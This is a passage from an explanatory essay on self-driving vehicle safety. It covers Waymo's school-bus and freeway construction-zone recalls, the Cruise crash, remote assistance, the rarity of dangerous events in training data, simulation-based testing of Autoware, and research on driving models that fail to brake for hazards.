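
Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between November 5 and 17 they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. The company filed the formal recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

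The case does not fit Cummings's ladder well. She thinks machines can manage well-established rules, and stopping for a school bus is one. The software had that rule but applied another instead. Her warning about machines picking the wrong procedure describes the failure better.

Waymo said that the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin officials disagreed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they knew of at least three incidents after November 17, by which time the update had reached every vehicle. The NTSB has since begun investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*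 describes another incident on March 25, while children were boarding.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation into Waymo school bus incidents and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy had worked. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential. The agency will also try to determine what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It had announced no result by early December.

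### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's vehicles also failed at roadworks, and failed again after a repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that one of its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and that five more did so on April 19. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

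Waymo said that in the May entries the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Misjudging which hazard matters more is the kind of mistake the vehicles made beside school buses. Failing to recognise the zone is closer to what happened in Tempe. The cones were in plain view, but the software did not conclude from them that the lane was closed.

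The entries also came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly, but vehicles that run the same software are likely to misread it in the same way.

Waymo took its vehicles off freeways in May, began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The update improved how vehicles recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made a vehicle slow down when it detected that it might be in one.

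*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that vehicles entered closed lanes again in the autumn, with eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The next day, another vehicle tried to overtake police officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it. A human driver understands a patrol car doing this as an instruction to stay back, but the vehicle's manoeuvre suggests that the software treated it as slow traffic.

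California barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways on November 11, according to Fortune. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed to workers and equipment in the construction zones and called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November it had no permanent fix and was keeping the vehicles off freeways as an interim remedy.

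The June update does not seem to have slowed the rate of entries much. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The comparison is rough because the spring list may be incomplete and nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles the fleet drove in each period. If it drove many more in the autumn, the update may have helped a good deal.

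Waymo filed another recall on the same day because its vehicles did not always stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. It had already deployed a fix. Farrah's picture of a Waymo vehicle obeying an officer in Los Angeles shows that the vehicles can follow hand signals at least some of the time. A recall in May concerned floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a vehicle on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

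### The Cruise crash

None of Waymo's school-bus or closed-lane incidents led to a reported injury. A misjudgement of this type had much worse results in the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's closure. The Cruise taxi braked hard but hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then moved off again at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. The woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not track her as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

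Pulling over is the right response to many minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but the automated car misidentified the kind of collision that had just happened. A human driver, with far fewer sensors, would have seen a woman fall in front of the car and not reappear, and would have inferred that she was underneath. Cummings thinks machine learning lacks this kind of top-down reasoning.

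### Remote assistance

Companies employ remote assistants because they do not expect the software to handle every strange situation alone. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how remote assistance works. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out their answers.

Remote assistance staff generally cannot steer, brake or accelerate. They look at the vehicle's camera images and answer a question, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a route while the automated driving system continues to drive. The exception is Tesla, whose staff can take over and drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. About half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work overseas, and the company has told the Senate that it has agents in the Philippines. It requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one.

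Connection delays vary by company. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, but up to 500 in the worst case. Motional's signals take about 300 milliseconds to reach its staff and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but that research concerns people who steer from a distance, not agents who advise a vehicle. A question to an overseas agent and the reply take about half a second in transit, and the agent also needs time to look at the scene and decide. Remote assistance is therefore too slow for an emergency even over the fastest of these connections, and the software has to handle emergencies alone.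 The delay matters much less to a vehicle that has already stopped, if the scene does not change while it waits.

A remote assistant's wrong answer can matter a great deal, though. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. On January 12, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The vehicle sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's stop arms were out and its red lights were flashing. The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus, and so did the car behind it.

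It seems unlikely that the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture, the two possibilities Markey's office asks about. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and this assistant was in Michigan. A delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly explain a wrong answer about a bus that had been stopped while four cars went by. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

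All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that its system can reject a suggestion, but in Austin it did not. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because software asks for help when it is unsure, which is when it has the least reason to overrule the answer. Suppose the software is 99% sure that a bus's signals are on, and that assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. If an assistant says the signals are off, the software should still put the chance that they are on at about 67%, so it should stay where it is. If it was only 50% sure to begin with, the same answer should bring the chance down to about 2%, and driving on would look safe.

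A cautious designer could set a stricter standard for school buses, for example by requiring two people to agree before the vehicle moves. About six weeks before the Austin incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria for letting a vehicle proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### Whose judgement it is

An automated vehicle arguably deserves some credit for hard cases that a person resolves, because knowing when to ask is part of good judgement, and many human drivers lack it. On East Oltorf Street, the software stopped and asked the right question, while four human drivers went past the bus. The vehicle's error came from the person assisting it. SAE International also does not count remote assistance as supervision, so a vehicle that asks for advice can still operate at Level 4.

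How much credit the software deserves depends largely on how often it requests help from staff, and every company refused to tell Markey. If two fleets had identical crash rates, but one requested help every 10 miles and the other every 10,000, their passengers would be equally safe. However, the first fleet's software would be relying on people to interpret ordinary streets, so its crash record would be weak evidence of how well it would drive without them. Waymo's crash rates also reflect the vehicles and the staff working together.

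This objection applies to the broad claim that the machine is a better driver, but largely not to the claims about reaction time, attention and field of view. A remote assistant cannot react quickly enough to brake for a child, so a driverless vehicle acts without remote help in the last two seconds before a collision.

Remote assistance also cannot help when the software is wrong but has too much confidence in its decision to request it. Nothing in Waymo's recall report suggests that the vehicles that drove off to avoid blocking school buses had requested assistance first. The Cruise taxi began to pull over on its own. Part of Waymo's June remedy for construction zones was to make more remote assistance available once a vehicle had entered one, which does not prevent it from entering.

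### How much these failures matter

Waymo and its supporters can reply that people do all these things too. Five human drivers and one automated vehicle passed the bus in Austin on January 12. People also drive into roadworks, and some of them are drunk or asleep. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

The reply is fair, but nobody can test it without knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus and fails to stay stopped. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one, but no published document gives the number. The comparison also depends on which human driver is used. Waymo's vehicles may well do better than the average driver, but an attentive and careful driver who has stopped for a school bus does not drive on while the stop arm is out.

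The rule against passing a stopped bus exists because the bus can hide a child. Waymo's recall report stresses that no vehicle hit anybody while passing a bus and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working throughout. A vehicle that breaks the rule while still watching for children is safer than a driver who breaks it while texting, but it may still see a child too late to stop. A car that passes a bus at 20 mph, responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 8.4 metres to stop. If a child stepped out from in front of the bus 3 metres ahead, the car would hit them at more than 19 mph. At 5 mph, the same car would stop in about a metre. Waymo reports that one vehicle slowed to 5 mph before it proceeded, but does not give the speeds of the others.

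The absence of injuries is also weak evidence because there were so few passes. Kalra and Paddock's method for deaths per mile also applies here. If 19 passes produced no collision, the data are still consistent with a risk of up to about 15% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, but the Austin record is too small to show how much lower.

The industry's best reply is that one repair reaches every vehicle. Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, less than two months after the first known incident, and no campaign to educate drivers could match that. But the fault had also arrived through a software update. Waymo's vehicles had always had features meant to keep them out of a bus's way, and those features caused no known trouble of this kind until the new software reached the fleet.

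The repair clearly did not end the problem, since NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after it, but it may have worked in part. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 24 school weeks followed before the end of May. Even if the repair had halved the weekly rate of incidents, 57% of them would have come after it, and more if the fleet was growing.

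One reason is that the same illegal act can have several causes. The November 2025 update dealt with software that prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. In Austin on January 12, the vehicle stayed stopped and requested help, then passed the bus because the answer it received was wrong. An update that removes one cause leaves the others in place until somebody finds them. Similarly, the June repair did not prevent the freeway entries in October and November. Waymo told Reuters in November 2026 that it had made further improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations is the best sign so far that the later repairs have worked, although schools were closed for part of that time and citations count only the violations that a camera or an officer caught.

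## Testing rare events, and whether newer models handle them

Waymo discovered its school-bus and closed-lane faults from its vehicles' behavior on public roads. Engineers would rather find such faults earlier, but dangerous situations are rare, so driving data contain few examples of them. This makes it hard to train software to handle these situations and to test whether the training worked.

### The curse of rarity

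Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University call the scarcity of dangerous events in driving data the "curse of rarity". In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they report that ordinary examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one. The usual methods for training on lopsided data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

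A neural network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts it to do better on a batch of examples. If one clip in a million shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and each batch holds 1,000 clips, only about one batch in 1,000 will contain such a clip. The other batches still push the network in various directions, and that noise can bury the correction from the one batch that contains it.

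Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, ignoring the ordinary clips would leave the average correction unchanged and cut its variance, a measure of random scatter, at least a millionfold in this example. The main assumption is that the corrections from ordinary clips cancel out on average. In practice, somebody first has to pick out the dangerous clips. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that these must include both crashes and near misses, so that the network learns from escapes as well as failures. Tesla has proposed finding useful clips with "shadow mode", which compares what a human driver did with what the software would have done.

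The shortage of examples gets worse as a vehicle improves. If a vehicle mishandles something once in 10,000 miles, a million miles provide 100 examples to learn from. Once engineers have made it ten times better, a million miles provide only 10. Failures also become rarer in testing, which is why Kalra and Paddock's mileage requirements for proving a low death rate are so large.

Rare events such as crashes can happen in ordinary conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They sensibly conclude that testers should not concentrate on unusual cases, but those cases could still be more dangerous per mile. If 1% of miles were unusual and 10% of crashes happened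 on them, those miles would have 11 times the crash rate of the rest.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can make dangerous events happen as often as they like in a simulator. The simulated crash rate is then far too high, but they can correct it because they know how much more common they made each event. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to cars cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle.

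Suppose one in 10,000 overtaking cars cuts in sharply, and the vehicle under test crashes in one of every 20 sharp cut-ins. Its true crash rate is then 5 per million overtakings. The table compares a simulation that copies real traffic with one in which half of the overtaking cars cut in sharply.

| | Copy of real traffic | Sharp cut-ins in half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected sharp cut-ins | 1 | 5,000 |
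| Expected crashes | 0.05 | 250 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per million | Usually 0 | About 5 |

The weight is the event's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation, here 0.0001 / 0.5. Adding up the weights of all the crashes and dividing by the number of runs gives the estimate:

crash rate ≈ (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>) / *n*

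where *k* is the number of crashes and *n* the number of runs. With 250 crashes of weight 0.0002 in 10,000 runs, this comes to 0.000005, the true rate. The copy of real traffic would produce no crash at all 95% of the time, and would need 50 million runs to produce 250.

Real traffic involves many vehicles that make choices many times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every choice the engineers altered. If they altered every choice, a few runs would have enormous weights and the estimate would vary widely. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a few well-chosen changes were enough. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, the simulator identifies the most dangerous vehicle at each moment, based on how likely each of its possible manoeuvres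 is and how likely that manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It makes that vehicle more aggressive while the others drive normally.

The result is only as good as the simulator's model of normal driving. If drivers cut in sharply once in 2,000 times rather than the assumed once in 10,000, the estimate in the example is five times too low, however many runs the engineers do. Researchers have therefore worked to make simulated people crash realistically. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* simulated a real roundabout and produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws test cases from recordings of real driving, choosing a set that is representative but also covers the high-risk extremes.

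No weighting can account for an event that the simulator never produces. Tests in a simulator that has no school buses with stop arms and no patrol cars running traffic breaks will produce no failures involving either.

### The Michigan tests of Autoware

In October 2026, the Michigan group (Liu, Wang and colleagues) published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The group used a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track, to run two tests on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of an open-source Level 4 system that researchers use widely.

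The first resembles a driving-licence exam. It covers 14 skills through 783 situations, each run three times, and a system fails a skill if it has a single collision. The researchers left out situations that were trivially easy and those where a crash was unavoidable. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills.

| Skill | Runs ending in collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 78 of 99 (79%) |
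| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 109 of 153 (71%) |
| Vehicle turning left across its path | 165 of 297 (56%) |
| Car merging into a roundabout ahead of it | 102 of 222 (46%) |
| Turning right | 36 of 111 (32%) |
| Merging into a roundabout | 8 of 120 (7%) |
| Vehicle turning right ahead of it | 6 of 216 (3%) |
| Turning left across traffic | 7 of 273 (3%) |
| Cut-ins, following, a car drifting over from the next lane, crosswalks, a badly stopped car, traffic lights | None |

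These crashes came from bad prediction or planning, not from perception. The researchers bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the true position of every object, so it had perfect all-round sensing and never stopped monitoring.

The left-turn test shows this most clearly. In 63 of the 165 collisions, the other vehicle began its turn when Autoware's was almost at the crossing point, too late for braking to help. In the other 102, Autoware was travelling at 5 metres per second (11 mph) and had between 9.3 and 19.3 metres in which to stop. It never braked in 23 of these. In the other 79 it braked weakly, starting a median of 2.3 seconds after the turn began. At that speed, a person who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would stop in 9.3 metres, so an ordinary attentive driver could have avoided essentially all 102.

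Autoware's response time also depended heavily on the situation. When a car cut in from the next lane, Autoware was braking within a tenth of a second in all 108 runs. When a pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk, the software began braking within 1.5 seconds and never hit anyone in 150 runs. When a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, its recorded response times ranged from 1.0 to 3.1 seconds, and it hit the pedestrian in most runs, including 21 of the 27 that the researchers rated low-risk. Uber's software had a similar weakness with pedestrians outside crosswalks in Tempe.

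Responding quickly did not always prevent a collision, either. In the 102 collisions with cars merging into a roundabout, Autoware usually started braking within 1.5 seconds, but in 96 of them its average deceleration was no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, about the same as a coasting car.

The second test used weighted simulation to estimate a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts among simulated traffic, and crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles. The human rate, from Michigan crash data, is 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware's was about 1,000 times higher. The human figure probably misses many minor bumps, but even if the true rate were double, Autoware's would still be about 500 times higher. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate, partly because the researchers tuned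 how often these drivers overlook a neighbouring vehicle until the mix of crashes matched the records.

The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. Autoware did not give up its right of way at roundabouts, and it reacted to an aggressive driver only once the other car was in its path. It stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Near one roundabout it sometimes froze when another car edged in at a particular angle. Autoware's developers fixed that fault after the researchers reported it.

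### What the tests say about commercial fleets

The Autoware numbers are not an estimate for Waymo, and Liu and colleagues accept that Autoware may not match commercial systems. At Autoware's rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would have produced more than 800,000 crashes. Even on the broadest count in the IIHS study, Waymo's vehicles crashed about 400 times less often than Autoware did in simulation.

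The exam also has no human baseline. Its high-risk situations require harder braking than 99% of the braking recorded from people in comparable situations, and one collision is enough to fail a skill, so a sample of ordinary drivers would probably fail some skills too. Autoware's failures in the easy situations are better evidence that something is wrong with it.

The researchers also ran the exam on a real car, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD version 12.5.5, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. They chose two of the skills that Autoware had failed badly, responding to a vehicle turning left across the car's path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten runs at about 20 mph, using its own cameras. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such tests would still pass ten in a row about one time in 18.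 Tesla has since replaced that version of FSD.

For commercial fleets, the Michigan work is mostly useful as a method. Outsiders can run the exam without access to a company's software, and unlike a crash rate, it separates reacting to a hazard from recognising that one is developing. Liu and colleagues did not test any commercial driverless fleet. A weighted simulation of one would require the company's software and sensor data simulated realistically enough to test what the software recognises.

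### Models that bring general knowledge to driving

Liu and Feng suggest three ways to overcome the curse of rarity. The first is to gather or generate more dangerous examples. The second is to make dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that warn of hidden traffic, although they caution that combining the extra information can add delay. The third is to build software that generalises better. People learn to drive in under 100 hours because they already know a great deal about the world, and a model trained on large amounts of text and images might give driving software some of that knowledge. If it did, it would weaken Cummings's argument that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning.

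Researchers have built two kinds of driving software on this idea. Vision-language-action models start from the kind of network that powers chatbots and learn to produce a driving plan from camera images. World-action models start from a network that generates video, in the hope that it has learned how scenes unfold. Both do well on the standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of uneventful driving.

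In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested how six such models respond to a sudden hazard. They edited more than 4,000 real driving scenes, recorded at 3 to 25 mph, inserting a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the vehicle would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Nothing else in the images changed, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes came from the hazard. An off-the-shelf detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

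The table covers hazards two seconds ahead. Each figure shows how many percentage points seeing the hazard added to the share of safe plans. A safe plan is one that neither caused a collision nor left the road.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
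| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Four of the six models drove on almost as if the road were empty. The two Alpamayo models, from the chipmaker Nvidia, were at a disadvantage because the scenes used a camera arrangement they were not trained on. They did better on scenes like those in their training data, but even in the best case, when Alpamayo 1.5 faced a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of its plans were unsafe. Most of these collisions were avoidable. A car doing 25 mph covers 22 metres in two seconds and can stop in under 8 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which leaves 1.3 seconds to respond.

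The Alpamayo models write short reasoning before they plan, so Theodoridis and colleagues could compare the reasoning with the plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned them and called for slowing or stopping, but the plan mostly did not brake hard enough. The researchers then swapped the texts between the edited and original scenes. The right text helped somewhat when the hazard was visible, but both models still collided in most cases even when the text explicitly told them to stop immediately. The models had a different weakness with stationary cars, which the text described as stationary only 33% of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2.

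The Alpamayo models' handling of the pedestrians complicates the division of labour in Fitts's list and Cummings's ladder. Both suggest that a machine will fail to recognise an unusual situation but succeed at the simple, quick action that follows, and the models did roughly the opposite.

### Teaching a model to brake

Training may explain part of the failure. ReCogDrive's developers released a copy of the model after each of its three training stages. Its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8, but its response to a stationary car got worse. At low speeds, seeing the car raised the share of safe plans by 10.4 points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. This fits the curse of rarity, since the training data contained hardly any emergencies.

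Adding emergencies to the last training stage would not have been enough either. That stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several plans and training strengthens the ones that score best. Theodoridis and colleagues had the model try 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes. Because the model almost never brakes hard, training would have strengthened a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

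They therefore trained the model on 11,742 hazardous scenes they had made, each with a calculated plan to brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and stop a metre short of the object. They added an equal number of ordinary scenes, and an equal number with the object off to one side so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. The training was short and changed only the part of the model that turns its representation of a scene into movement.

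Before the extra training, showing the model a hazard raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 points on average, compared with 41.4 points afterwards. The model's score on ordinary driving fell slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for standing animals, which were not in the extra training, with a gain of 28.1 points. In unedited scenes with a real stopped vehicle ahead, where the researchers changed only the speed given to the model, safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

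These results favour the industry's side. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that rare situations are endless but call for few behaviours, so developers can teach those behaviours directly and rely on the model's general knowledge to recognise when to use them. The results from the animals and the real scenes support this for braking. It is less clear whether the argument extends to the failures on public roads, where vehicles chose the wrong behaviour, as Cruise's taxi did when it pulled over. Nearly half of the plans in the real scenes were still unsafe, although some of the hazards were too close for any braking to help.

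The scoring may make all six models look worse than they are. Each model produced one plan from one moment, and the researchers scored its first four seconds as if the vehicle would follow it without replanning. A real vehicle makes a new plan several times a second, so it could improve on a weak first response. Replanning may not be enough for these models, though, because their plans improved even less when the hazard was closer. Leaving out the collisions that braking could not prevent also hardly changed the results. All six are research models, and the test covers only one kind of emergency.

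### Fast and slow paths

If understanding a scene takes time, a vehicle may need separate software for emergencies that leave no time for it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Waymo runs two networks side by side. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate each object quickly and precisely. The other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole. A third network uses both outputs to decide what the vehicle should do.

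The two paths compensate for each other's weaknesses. A model like Gemini builds its answer piece by piece, which can take a long and unpredictable time, and it can misplace objects, miss them or report ones that are not there. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. Waymo's fast path also identifies what it detects, unlike PerceptIn's cruder one. Dolgov also values being able to check each part separately. Engineers who know which objects were in a scene can check whether the fast network found them all.

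Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, prefer a single large network that handles everything, and expect simpler designs to outperform more complex ones as models grow. The difference between the two approaches may be smaller than it sounds, because Wayve's design also includes a "safety expert" component, and Wayve has written about giving its models a safety reflex.

Waymo trains its three networks together, so corrections to the final decision also adjust both paths. This may help avoid the gap between recognition and action in the Alpamayo models. But the deciding network has to learn from examples how much weight to give each path when they disagree, and driving data contains few examples in which the slow path is right about something strange.

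The division works best when an emergency is either sudden and simple, like a child running out, or puzzling and slow, like a stopped school bus. Closed freeway lanes are harder because they can be both puzzling and fast. If the slower network took one second to interpret a row of cones, a vehicle at 65 mph would travel 29 metres in that time. Slowing down, as Waymo's June update required, gives the system more time to interpret the scene, but only if some part of the system first detects that the scene may be unusual.
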